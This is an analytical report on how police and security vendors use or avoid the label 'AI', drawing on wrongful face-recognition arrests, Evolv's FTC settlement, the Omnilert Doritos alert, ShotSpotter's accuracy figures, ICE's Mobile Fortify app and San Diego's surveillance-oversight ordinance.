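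Press accounts have also confused who did what. Coen (2026), in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, describes Heck as allegedly responsible for using AI to identify Lipps, but ABC News notes that the complaint does not accuse him of using it himself. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) attributes the identification to a "face recognition camera", although the investigator had run a search on a photo from a fake ID. Vagle attributes the Fargo chief's admissions to the West Fargo police. A reader relying on any of these accounts could blame the wrong person.

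### Does "AI error" protect officers?

Vagle argues that AI can let police avoid accountability, whether or not they intend to. An officer could, for example, blame the machine. In the Lipps and Dillon cases, however, the people who emphasised AI error were mostly journalists and the lawyers suing the police. The Fargo police at first stressed the human work behind the arrest, which is nearly the opposite excuse.

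Detroit police blamed a machine in an older case. They arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match and held him for about thirty hours. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in his lawsuit, officers later admitted that the computer had got it wrong. They did not call it "AI", and their department still had to pay him.

Some officers avoided consequences. O'Connell's department promoted him to corporal in December 2024, about four months after Dillon's arrest. The lead deputy in Nick's case is not on the Brady List, a register of officers whom defence lawyers could challenge in court over their honesty. A spokesperson for the prosecutors who keep the list told Webster-Bass that officers generally go on it for offences such as dishonesty, "not for mistakes".

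That reason has nothing to do with AI. It would equally protect a deputy who arrested the wrong man because of a bad tip. Relying on a machine may make a careless arrest look more like an honest mistake, and so help the officer indirectly, but the spokesperson's explanation doesn't show this. Ozer and colleagues' experiments also give little reason to expect it, since people did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm.

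Researchers could test the claim on real cases by comparing how often officers faced discipline after wrongful arrests that began with a face match and after those that began with an anonymous tip. The arrests should come from the same departments and involve similar crimes. So few face-match cases are known that only a very large difference would be detectable.

The Fargo case gives more support to Vagle's other argument, that AI tools can leave police knowing less about their own decisions. A chief who doesn't know which software produced a match can't ask how often it is wrong or whether anyone approved it. This weakens accountability even if no officer makes an excuse.

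### Does "human error" protect makers and buyers?

Companies and agencies that supply face search can respond to a wrongful arrest by saying that the police should have checked the match. Vagle quotes the maker of the software used in Lipps's case as saying that it was "designed to function as one tool within a broader investigative process" and that officers must corroborate a match independently. This is sound advice, but if the instructions require corroboration, every wrongful arrest becomes a failure to follow them, and no number of such arrests would count against the product.

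The sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, made a similar argument about Dillon. His office runs FACES, the state face search system that WUSF names as the one used in the case, and was originally a defendant in Dillon's suit. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the office denied responsibility and pointed to an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach to send officers for training before they used the system. The amended complaint of July 2026 drops Pinellas as a defendant and says only that the sergeant searched "an FRT [facial recognition technology] database".

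No maker of face recognition software is a defendant in either Lipps's suit or Dillon's amended one. Plaintiffs in civil rights suits over arrests normally sue officers and the governments that employ them, so the makers might be absent whatever anyone had said about the cause. This is a simpler explanation than the claim that blaming "human error" protects makers, though their absence fits both.

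The plaintiffs did sue Fargo and Jacksonville Beach, whose police forces use the software. They blame the forces' training and supervision as well as individual officers. Jacksonville Beach had a written policy that matches were only investigative leads, but according to the complaint, it did not tell officers what evidence they needed before seeking a warrant or when an image was too poor to search. If that is right, O'Connell's mistakes were human errors that his department had done little to prevent.

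"Human error" is also too vague to show what needs fixing. In Dillon's case, one officer photographed a screen instead of copying the video, a sergeant passed on a percentage without explaining it, and O'Connell left out evidence against the match. Better images might have prevented the false match. If the sergeant had explained the percentage, O'Connell might have been more cautious, but that would not have helped if, as the complaint alleges, he deliberately left out evidence.

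### Who paid, apologised or faced a lawsuit

Most of the cost so far has fallen on the people the police arrested.

| Person arrested | Official response | Money and lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | Chief admitted errors and apologised to the community, but not to her | Seeks $10 million from Fargo and Heck; the city wants the suit dismissed |
| Robert Dillon | No apology, according to his complaint; investigator promoted | Suing Jacksonville Beach, O'Connell, the sergeant and the Jacksonville sheriff |
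| Nick | Prosecutors kept the lead deputy off the Brady List | Case cost him $45,000 |
| Jalil Richardson | Prosecutors dropped the charges | Lost his job and house |
| Robert Williams | Officers admitted that the computer got it wrong | Detroit police settled for $300,000 |

The $300,000 settlement, reported by Action News Jax, came with new safeguards for face searches. It is the only payment by police in the table. The department paid it, so it isn't evidence that any officer or software company bore the cost.

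*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Zibolski cited the active investigation as his reason for not apologising to Lipps. Her lawyer, Dane DeKrey, said that the authorities had dropped the charges but never formally stated that she was not involved. Without such a statement, a future employer who finds the arrest online may assume that prosecutors merely lacked evidence.

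Zibolski has since left, but Electric 94.9 reports that he filed for retirement weeks before the press conference where he admitted the errors. WIVK's *Tennessee Woman Sues Fargo, Former Detective After Wrongful Arrest* (2026) calls Heck a former detective. Neither departure is evidence of discipline. The interim chief told A&E that the original investigation "could have been more complete" and that the department had adopted a formal policy on face recognition.

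Lipps's federal suit, filed in September 2026, makes five claims, including malicious prosecution and violation of her civil rights. By early December, Fargo had denied all her allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would bar her from bringing the same claims again. The denial doesn't contradict the chief's public admission, because a police department can concede that an investigation was poor and still argue that it broke no law. The Kentucky suit is further along, because the judge has already refused to dismiss Osorio's claim against the detective. If the judges ask what other evidence the detective had, as the Kentucky judge did, neither ruling will depend on whether the software counts as AI.

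## How sellers and agencies use or avoid the word "AI"

A company selling a scanner to a school has more reason to care about the word "AI" than a judge in a wrongful-arrest suit, because the word may help sell the scanner. Advertisements, investor letters and court filings show who uses the word and for which audience, but they can't show that it changed anyone's mind, because they don't compare buyers who saw the same product under different names.

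### A weapon scanner and its advertising

Evolv Technologies makes Evolv Express, a gate that scans people for weapons as they walk into schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC, the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, accused the company of making false claims. According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Evolv also said that AI made the scanners more accurate and cost-effective. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 had its scanners.

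In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC's announcement doesn't define that rate, but it probably means that about half the people walking through set off a false alarm. In a school of 1,000 students, that would mean around 500 unnecessary checks every morning. It is less likely to mean that half the alarms were false, because the other half would then have been real weapons.

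Evolv added a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives. It warned customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to use conveyor belts to divert harmless items. A school would need staff and conveyor belts for ordinary metal detectors too, so this advice undercuts the claim about labour costs.

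Evolv had also insisted that Express was a "weapons detection" system and not a "metal detector". The FTC's complaint, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, called this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metallic things. The FTC objected that AI did not deliver the advantages Evolv advertised, but its announcement does not allege that Express contained no AI. The case still fits the idea of AI washing, since a product can contain software that learns from data and perform much like an ordinary one.

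Evolv agreed to a court order that the FTC submitted in its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, false alarms, testing or use of AI. It also required the company to tell certain schools that they could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv may still call its products AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* quotes Evolv's interim chief executive as saying that the inquiry was about "past marketing language" and that the settlement included no monetary relief.

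Investors are due to receive more, a $15 million settlement that Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) puts at about 9% of the estimated maximum damages. A judge gave it preliminary approval in April 2026, according to the law firm Kessler Topaz's page *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*. The investors complained about Evolv's accounting and contracts as well as its product, so it is unclear how much of the settlement is for claims about AI.

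SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) still describes Evolv's products as "AI-powered" and reports that the company gained 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026. Those customers may have believed the label, or ignored it and wanted shorter queues.

### An alert about a bag of crisps

Baltimore's city schools signed a $5.5 million deal with Evolv, and the neighbouring county's schools paid $2.6 million for a different product, according to Parker and Pryce in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*. The county's supplier, Omnilert, sells software that searches security-camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025, the software sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos with his teammates outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

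The Baltimore Banner gives the school officials' timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School safety staff and a state school-safety official reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrived, after a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

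Human review caught the error within two minutes, but the principal, who had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, acted on it anyway. The state's inspector general for education found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text that cancelled the alert. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Sending an alert to more people makes it more likely that someone will spot a mistake, but also that someone will call the police without knowing that a colleague has ruled the threat out.

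The four students sued in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a summary of press coverage of the complaint, says that officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the boys before one explained, "it's the Omnilert." The complaint also alleges that Omnilert's reviewers had looked at the image and passed it on.

If the officers were told only about a suspicious person with a weapon, the label "AI" can't have affected how they approached the boys. Hearing that the report came from a software alert might even have helped the officers. In the explanation, the officer used the product's brand name, not "AI".

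The software was 90% confident it had found a gun, according to a complaint reported in International Business Times' *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026). To interpret that score, a principal would need to know how often past alerts with the same score had shown a gun. A reader could easily assume nine times out of ten, but the district's experience gives some reason to doubt that. Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. This doesn't show how often 90% alerts are wrong, because a correct alert about a police officer's own gun wouldn't require a call, and other alerts may have had lower scores.

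Omnilert, the inspector general and school officials described the fault differently. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the odd lighting, the bag's colours and how Allen held it. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and movement of Allen's hand, not to the bag. School officials said that the software had worked as intended and that the principal had not known the alert had been cancelled. About a week later, the district announced retraining. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had attended the original training, because nobody produced attendance records.

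If the software is only meant to pick out images for people to check, no false alert counts as a failure. This makes the claim that it is "working as intended" hard to test. The face search makers' reply that police should have corroborated a match is hard to test for the same reason.

The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no bias, because it analyzes objects and does not use information about race or gender. This reasoning is weak because software can make more mistakes about one group even without information about race, for example if cameras capture dark skin less clearly in poor light. To test for bias, the district would have to compare how often the software falsely flags students of different races. Allen's grandfather raised a separate possibility, which testing the software could not settle, that the principal might not have called the police about white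 students.

The students' suit names the software's maker, Omnilert, unlike the suits over Angela Lipps's and Robert Dillon's arrests. The students accuse Omnilert of negligence and want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Omnilert Litigation*). *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) treats the suit as a test of the promises these companies make to schools.

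### One gunshot detector, several descriptions

SoundThinking's main product is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. The company has described it very differently to different audiences.

In 2021, as critics questioned the use of ShotSpotter evidence in criminal trials, the company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, contacted the ACLU to dispute its criticism. According to an October update to the ACLU's *Four Problems with the ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*, Clark said that the algorithms that locate a gunshot were not "deep-learning black boxes" and that their maths could be done by hand. He acknowledged that a more complex AI algorithm filtered out other noises before human analysts listened to the recordings.

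In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, published in SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Clark calls the firm "a physical-world AI company" and ShotSpotter "our deepest expression of physical-world AI". He says he is making this case because he thinks the shares should be worth more, or as he puts it, "the market has not yet fully priced what we are building".

Clark's two descriptions don't contradict each other, because ShotSpotter uses both AI and geometry, and the product may have changed between them. But Clark emphasised the geometry when AI was a reason to distrust the evidence, and emphasised AI when it was a reason to buy the company's shares.

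The annual report also contains a contrast that the passage of time can't explain. The company's filing to the US securities regulator follows Clark's letter, and its business overview says that SoundThinking's plate reader uses AI and that its weapon detector is "AI-based", but introduces ShotSpotter as a "gunshot detection, location and alerting system". This could be a deliberate choice by lawyers or wording left over from earlier years, when "AI" impressed investors less.

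*Acoustic Gunshot Detection Systems* (Mammino, 2022) reports that the company presents ShotSpotter to police departments as a complement to "precision policing", a way of focusing enforcement while building trust with residents. For the public, the undated *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* on the company's website describes "sophisticated machine algorithms" whose results "acoustic experts" confirm. Its explanation of how the system works does not mention AI.

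On the same page, the company says ShotSpotter is not surveillance equipment because its sensors respond to loud bangs and not to voices. San Francisco classifies it as surveillance, as the title of the city's *Shotspotter Audio Recorder Annual Surveillance Report 2024* (2024) shows. The company's answer is reasonable if "surveillance" means listening to conversations, but not if it means monitoring a neighbourhood for the police. Sellers dealing with a city council may have more reason to avoid the word "surveillance" than "AI", since some local laws give councils a say over surveillance technology.

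SoundThinking also uses prestigious words other than "AI". In its filing, the company says that ResourceRouter, a program that plans police patrols, directs them "in an objective way". Critics call this kind of claim math washing.

SoundThinking more consistently labels its plate reader, PlateRanger, as AI. In his letter, Clark presents it as one layer of an AI platform and calls its market "vehicle intelligence". He also sees an opportunity in the controversy around a rival plate-reader company, and presents SoundThinking as more careful with data. According to the filing, PlateRanger uses AI and machine learning "to enhance investigative efficiency". US immigration authorities describe a plate-scanning tool of their own in similar terms. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes an official description saying the tool helps investigators find vehicle movements "that might otherwise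 be missed".

These descriptions include promises of faster investigations but omit how often the software misreads a plate. Even a correct reading identifies only the vehicle. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes immigration officers in Oregon who checked a van's plate, found the registered owner on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving.

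### What ShotSpotter's accuracy figures count

SoundThinking claims on its public page that ShotSpotter was 97% accurate from 2019 to 2021, with false positives below 0.5%. The ACLU cites a Chicago study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group critical of ShotSpotter. The study reports that police found no incident involving a gun when they first responded to 88.7% of alerts.

Both figures can be correct because they count different things, but neither gives the true rate of false alerts. The company counts only the false positives that customers report. Suppose ShotSpotter sends 1,000 alerts, and police find no sign of a gun incident at 887 of the locations. If they report only four of those alerts to the company as mistakes, the false positive rate it calculates is 0.4%. But the 887 are not all false alarms because, as the company points out, a person can fire a gun and leave before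 police arrive.

SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Questions, Myths and Facts* adds that the analytics firm Edgeworth Analytics independently verified the 97% figure. If Edgeworth relied on the same customer reports, it could confirm the calculation but not find mistakes that nobody had reported. IPVM, a publication that tests security products, reviewed the debate and concluded that public data can't establish the false alert rate. It also called SoundThinking's calculation misleading and asked to run independent tests, but SoundThinking declined. In a fair test, testers would fire real guns and set off fireworks at times the company did not know in advance, then count the alerts.

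In August 2021, Chicago's inspector general published the most independent review the ACLU discusses. It questioned the "operational value" of SoundThinking's gunshot detection system and found that officers stopped and patted down more people in some neighbourhoods because they believed alerts were frequent there. Alerts can therefore affect residents who were nowhere near the supposed shot. Chicago did not renew its contract in 2024, which cost SoundThinking about $9 million a year in revenue.

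San Francisco's report shows how little proof a city may require. When asked whether ShotSpotter had been effective, the city answered "Yes" and cited a 21% fall in gun violence from the previous year. To know whether ShotSpotter caused any of that fall, the city would have to compare areas that had its microphones with similar areas that did not.

The terms "AI" and "machine algorithms" both leave out how much of the work people do. The Associated Press article *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* describes a company manual that lists factors for reviewers to consider, including whether a sound's pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". Reviewers reverse the algorithm's decision about 10% of the time, according to a summary of the AP's investigation by the NCJA, a criminal justice association. Because reviewers can agree with a mistake, the algorithm isn't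 necessarily right the other 90% of the time. The company told the AP that human review is a positive check on the algorithm.

Human review is a reliable check only if the reviewers are independent. The ACLU reports that a ShotSpotter expert testified in a 2016 trial that the company had reclassified a sound from a helicopter to a bullet at a police department's request. The expert said this happened "all the time" because the company trusted its police customers. A defendant's lawyer who asked only about the AI would have missed the reclassification. Clark told the ACLU that such apparent changes reflect the difference between a quick alert and the detailed report the company later prepares for court.

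### A possible match and a "definitive" one

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan faces. The app sends each photograph to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) systems, which compare it with existing records. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees both agencies, describes the matching as AI in its public *AI Use Case Inventory* and says that it returns "possible matches".

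Officials reportedly described the results very differently in private. Common Dreams quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying that ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, they also said an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated the person was not a citizen. This is a politician's account of a conversation, not a written policy, and the ACLU of Maine adds "if true" when it quotes him.

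Even a correct match could not justify that rule. A face match can help establish who somebody is, but determining their immigration status requires accurate, current records. An immigrant who later became a citizen might match an old photograph and still have the right to stay.

In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai described how an officer in Oregon had used the app to scan a detained woman's face and got a "similar person", but "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned somebody else. The judge wrote that only fingerprints could have made the officers certain. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports, based on testimony from a CBP official, that both names were wrong. One case can't show how often the app fails, but it refutes the claim that its matches are definitive.

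ICE also had little basis for such confidence. According to the inventory, ICE did not train, test or evaluate the matching software, which NEC supplies and CBP owns. The inventory lists pre-deployment testing as "in progress", although the app had been in use since May 2025. ICE was also still working on an appeal process for people the app misidentifies. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE have not met even the government's minimal transparency standards.

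The word "AI" appears in the inventory, next to the more cautious description of what the app returns, so these officials were not avoiding it. For a person stopped on the street, whether the officer treats the result as possible or definitive matters far more than whether the app is called AI. More officers could end up making that choice, because *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to offer a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. The article says the app "verifies" immigration status, which sounds closer to "definitive" than to "possible".

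### "Sees", "recognises" and "detects"

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to verbs that make software sound human, such as "sees" and "recognizes", because they do not tell a regulator what a system is supposed to do or how it could fail. A contract for software that can "see an apple" is less useful than one that specifies the image conditions, the required performance and the tolerated errors. Brookings recommends verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank", and would reserve "decide" for people and institutions.

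The advice about contracts is sound, but replacing the verb is not enough. Brookings lists "detect" as a better verb, but it is also the verb in "weapons detection", the phrase that the FTC called a marketing distinction. Neither "our scanner sees knives" nor "our scanner detects knives" can be tested until the seller specifies which knives, at what setting, and how many harmless bags will set off the alarm. Humanlike verbs may discourage buyers from asking for these details, but Brookings offers no experiment that shows this. Inie and colleagues found that humanlike descriptions did not make people reliably prefer a product.

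Brookings also argues that a sentence such as "AI verifies identity" hides the people responsible, and suggests naming the contractor, the developer and the threshold instead. With Mobile Fortify, for example, an officer who says "the app verified him" or "the app detected a match" leaves out NEC, which supplied the matching software; CBP, which runs it; and ICE, which put it into use without testing it.

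A misleading description may be false, vague, or true but easy to misunderstand, and a buyer has to check each kind differently. A single missed knife disproves "Detects all weapons". "Physical-world AI" is too vague to test, so a buyer has to ask the seller for a claim with numbers in it. The figure of under 0.5% for customer-reported false positives may be true, but a city council could mistake it for the share of alerts that are false. To find that share, the council would need to know how the company counted and have someone investigate a random sample of alerts, including those nobody complained about.

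## What the evidence means for oversight by affected communities

A city council that asks how a seller counts errors has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Several US cities have laws that give the council and the public a say at that point. San Diego, for example, used its law to keep a network of police license plate readers in December 2025 and to shut it down in November 2026.

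### Councils, commissions, registers, courts and panels

San Diego's council passed the TRUST Ordinance (Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology) in 2022. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) sets out the steps. A department first holds a public meeting in each council district where it plans to use a technology. It then writes an impact report, which explains how the technology works and whom it could harm, and a use policy, which limits what staff may do with it. The board has 90 days to advise the council. The council may approve the technology only if the benefits outweigh the costs, civil rights and liberties will be protected, and no effective alternative costs less and affects those rights less. The department reports back every year, and the council decides again whether to approve the technology.

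At the review on 16 November 2026, the council voted 7–0 to end police use of plate readers, and the police complied. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article reposted by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras. The police kept records they had already saved as evidence, and the rest were due for deletion.

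Oakland has a standing commission that reviews police technology in public, but its advice doesn't bind the council. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a new contract with Flock, the plate-reader company (Davis Vanguard, *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety*, 2025). A council committee then deadlocked, and in December the full council approved a two-year contract by 7–1 (Hoodline, *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns*, 2025). The police could keep using the plate readers but still had to explain their use to the commission, which reviewed their annual plate-reader report the following June (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission minutes, 2026).

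The City of San Diego keeps a public online register of the surveillance technologies its police department uses, and the city council reviewed 54 of them in December 2025 (Figueroa, 2025, *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network*). Departments originally had one year to get their existing technology approved, but by July 2023 they had identified hundreds of items and brought none to the council, which extended the deadline to September 2026 (KPBS, 2023).

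Courts can review a face search only if somebody tells them about it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant's lawyers details of the face search in his case, including the software's error rates. The lawyers could ask for these details because they knew about the search. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law* notes that police rarely disclose face matches and that most US states don't require them to. The judge who signed the warrant in the Cleveland murder case was not told about the face search and so could not review it.

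Citizens' panels bring together members of the public to hear evidence and make recommendations. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, ran one called the Citizens' Biometrics Council. Its 50 members called for independent oversight and stronger regulation of technologies such as face recognition, but police forces had no duty to follow their recommendations.

A panel can include people who would never speak at a council meeting, but only if the organisers look for them. If 5% of a city's residents live in the neighbourhoods with the most cameras, a random panel of 50 will include two or three of them on average, and has about an 8% chance of including none. Organisers who want these residents' views have to recruit extra members from those neighbourhoods.

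### When a name keeps a system out of review

San Diego wrote its ordinance because an earlier camera network had not gone through this kind of review. About a decade ago, the city agreed to a Sustainability Department proposal to spend $30 million on "Smart Streetlights", which would collect data on traffic and parking. According to PANA's article, the police took well over a year to realise that 3,000 of the streetlights contained cameras. The police began using the footage in 2018, and the network was switched off in 2020 after a public outcry.

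The name "streetlights" was accurate for the original purpose and became misleading when the use changed, without anyone necessarily intending it. If the police didn't know they had a surveillance network, residents who saw "streetlights" on a meeting agenda had little reason to suspect one. San Diego's ordinance now requires the council to approve any new purpose as well as any new device.

The City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) defines surveillance technology by what it does. It covers software and devices "used, designed, or primarily intended to observe, collect, retain, analyze, process or share" information that could be associated with a person or group. Its examples include plate readers, gunshot detectors and face recognition. The definition doesn't use the term "AI", so a seller can't avoid review by dropping the word.

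A seller or a police department may still be able to avoid review by describing a product differently. The ordinance exempts software that police use to analyse data from technology the council has already approved. Suppose the police bought a program that searches records from approved plate cameras for people whose journeys look suspicious. The program could reveal far more about residents than the cameras did, but the department could call it "analysis software" and argue that it needs no council vote. Opponents could reply that looking for suspicious journeys is a new purpose. The ordinance also exempts databases that other government agencies control, so it may matter whether the police describe a search as using their own tool or another agency's database.

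### One plate reader under three laws

The European Union's AI Act and the US government's AI inventories cover only systems that count as AI. The Act's 2024 text defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. An introductory note to the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

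A 2022 law requires US federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Its definition of AI comes from a defence act for 2019 and has five parts, any one of which is enough. The first covers a system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. Another covers techniques, including machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task. Guidance from the White House budget office excludes software that follows only human-written rules.

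Two license plate readers could have identical cameras and equal accuracy even though one learned to read plates from millions of photographs and the other uses rules that an engineer wrote.

| Law | Reader that learned from photographs | Reader with written rules | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI, but probably not "high-risk" if it only reads plates | Probably outside the Act | Partly in force; rules for listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027 |
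| US federal inventories | A federal agency would normally list it | No listing as AI | Already in force |
| San Diego ordinance | Needs council approval | Needs council approval | Existing technology needs approval since 9 September 2026 |

The date for high-risk systems comes from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for these systems through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

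Even the plate reader that counts as AI may face few duties under the EU Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and profiling people during criminal investigations, but not simply reading a number plate. Software that used the plate records to judge whose movements look suspicious could count as profiling. The Act would then regulate the analysis more strictly than the cameras, whereas San Diego's exemption could have the opposite effect. (European police must also follow data protection law, which applies whether or not a system is AI.)

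The US inventories don't cover city police. They also list systems without approving them, so a federal agency can disclose that it hasn't finished testing a system and keep using it. ICE did this with Mobile Fortify, its face-scanning app. Still, critics learned from the disclosure that testing was unfinished, which they might not otherwise have known.

A law based on function is a better trigger for local oversight than one based on a definition of AI, because a plate reader can send an officer after the wrong car whether or not it meets that definition. A definition of AI is more useful for rules about issues specific to software that learns, such as how the developer chose the training data. A city could include questions about those issues in a review required for every surveillance system.

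### Does "AI" put residents off or draw them in?

Langer and colleagues found that people associate the term "AI" with complexity, which might lead residents to leave the matter to experts. No experiment described here tested whether the term makes anyone less likely to attend a meeting or question a police chief. Recent meetings were well attended. More than 100 people signed up to speak at the Oakland committee, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The term may still have deterred some residents, because nobody counted the people who stayed at home, and at least one of San Diego's campaigners had relevant expertise, as a professor with a doctorate in information and computer science.

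The opposite risk is that oversight focuses on systems called "AI" and misses ordinary databases. The evidence for this is stronger, but it comes mainly from the wording of laws. A federal agency has to include a face-matching program in its AI inventory, but not a simple list of names and addresses that leads officers to the wrong house. Collins and Jones found that the term "artificial intelligence" lowered trust in the police, which suggests that it could make people more suspicious. They did not measure whether that suspicion led anyone to act.

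Recent disputes over license plate readers offer little sign that the "AI" label mattered. When Los Angeles delayed a trial of the cameras in October 2026, *Los Angeles Delays LAPD License Plate Reader Pilot Program Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) called them "AI-enabled", while the summary of *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) called them "automatic license plate readers". Both gave privacy as the reason for the delay. Opponents in San Diego and Oakland also objected mostly to who could search the records and how they might use them.

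### Questions that work whatever the system is called

A resident or council member can uncover most of the problems described so far by asking six questions. The answers below are invented examples about a license plate reader.

| Question | Adequate answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does it output? | "The text of a plate, a photograph, a time and a place. It does not identify the driver." | "Actionable vehicle intelligence." |
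| At what threshold does it send an alert? | "Only when its confidence score is above 95. We chose that after testing three settings." | "The vendor optimises the settings." |
| How often is it wrong here? | "We checked 1,000 random alerts from our own streets, including at night. In 42, it had misread the plate." | "It is more than 99% accurate." |
| Who checks an alert? | "A dispatcher compares the photograph with the plate and confirms that the car is still on the wanted list." | "There is always a human in the loop." |
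| What may an officer do after an alert? | "Follow the car. The officer may not stop it until the dispatcher has finished checking." | "It is one tool among many." |
| Who answers for errors? | "The head of patrol investigates each one and publishes the result. Here is how to complain." | "We take errors very seriously." |

Adequate answers can still reveal a problem. Forty-two errors in 1,000 alerts is 4.2%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, and a council might decide that this is too high. It could then ask for a higher threshold or a better check. The council can't act on the claim of 99% accuracy, because the seller may have counted individual characters or tested only clean plates in daylight. Sampling alerts also can't show how many wanted cars the system missed. To measure that, the police would have to drive cars with known plates past the cameras.

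Sellers often choose the threshold by default. In its guide, the board suggests that auditors check whether the seller has used the settings the department agreed to or left the defaults. Yet the guide's templates for impact reports and use policies have no line for a threshold or an error rate. In the impact report, departments are asked for scores and "the logic or algorithm used", which they could provide without disclosing how often the system is wrong. San Diego could fix this by adding a line for the threshold and a line for the error rate to one of these templates.

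The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) quotes an evasive answer from a police report, which said that Flock "adheres to all applicable cybersecurity industry standards, attestations, and frameworks". The board asked for a written statement from Flock that it had followed the city's policy, had shared no data beyond what the police had already reported, and had suffered no breach. The board couldn't check this itself because the access logs probably covered only San Diego's part of the company's system. A signed statement could be false, but it would be specific enough for the city to hold the company to it.

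This concern had a basis in experience. Police had acknowledged that the vendor "failed to shut off a switch", which let other California agencies access the data for three weeks, according to OB Rag's *Council Committee Approves Reauthorization of License Plate Readers for San Diego Police* (2025). The board also noted that an outside audit of Flock had not covered privacy, and that nobody at the city seemed to be reading such audits.

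The board also questioned the police's claim that plate readers had assisted with 11 homicides, asking how many homicides there were in a year. Even that total would not show how much the readers helped, because "assisted with" can mean anything from finding the killer to confirming what detectives already knew. Suppose detectives solved 40 of 50 murders, used plate readers in 11 of them, and would have solved 38 without the readers. The readers would then have led to two more solved murders.

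### Does oversight change what police use?

San Diego's privacy board recommended in November 2025 that the city stop using plate readers until the police fixed the problems it had found. It also told the council that Flock and the police were not complying with the ordinance. A council committee unanimously disregarded the recommendation a week later, as 10News reports, and the full council voted 5–3 in December to keep the readers. The board had also advised against the network in 2023, because the police had not supplied information that the ordinance required, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023).

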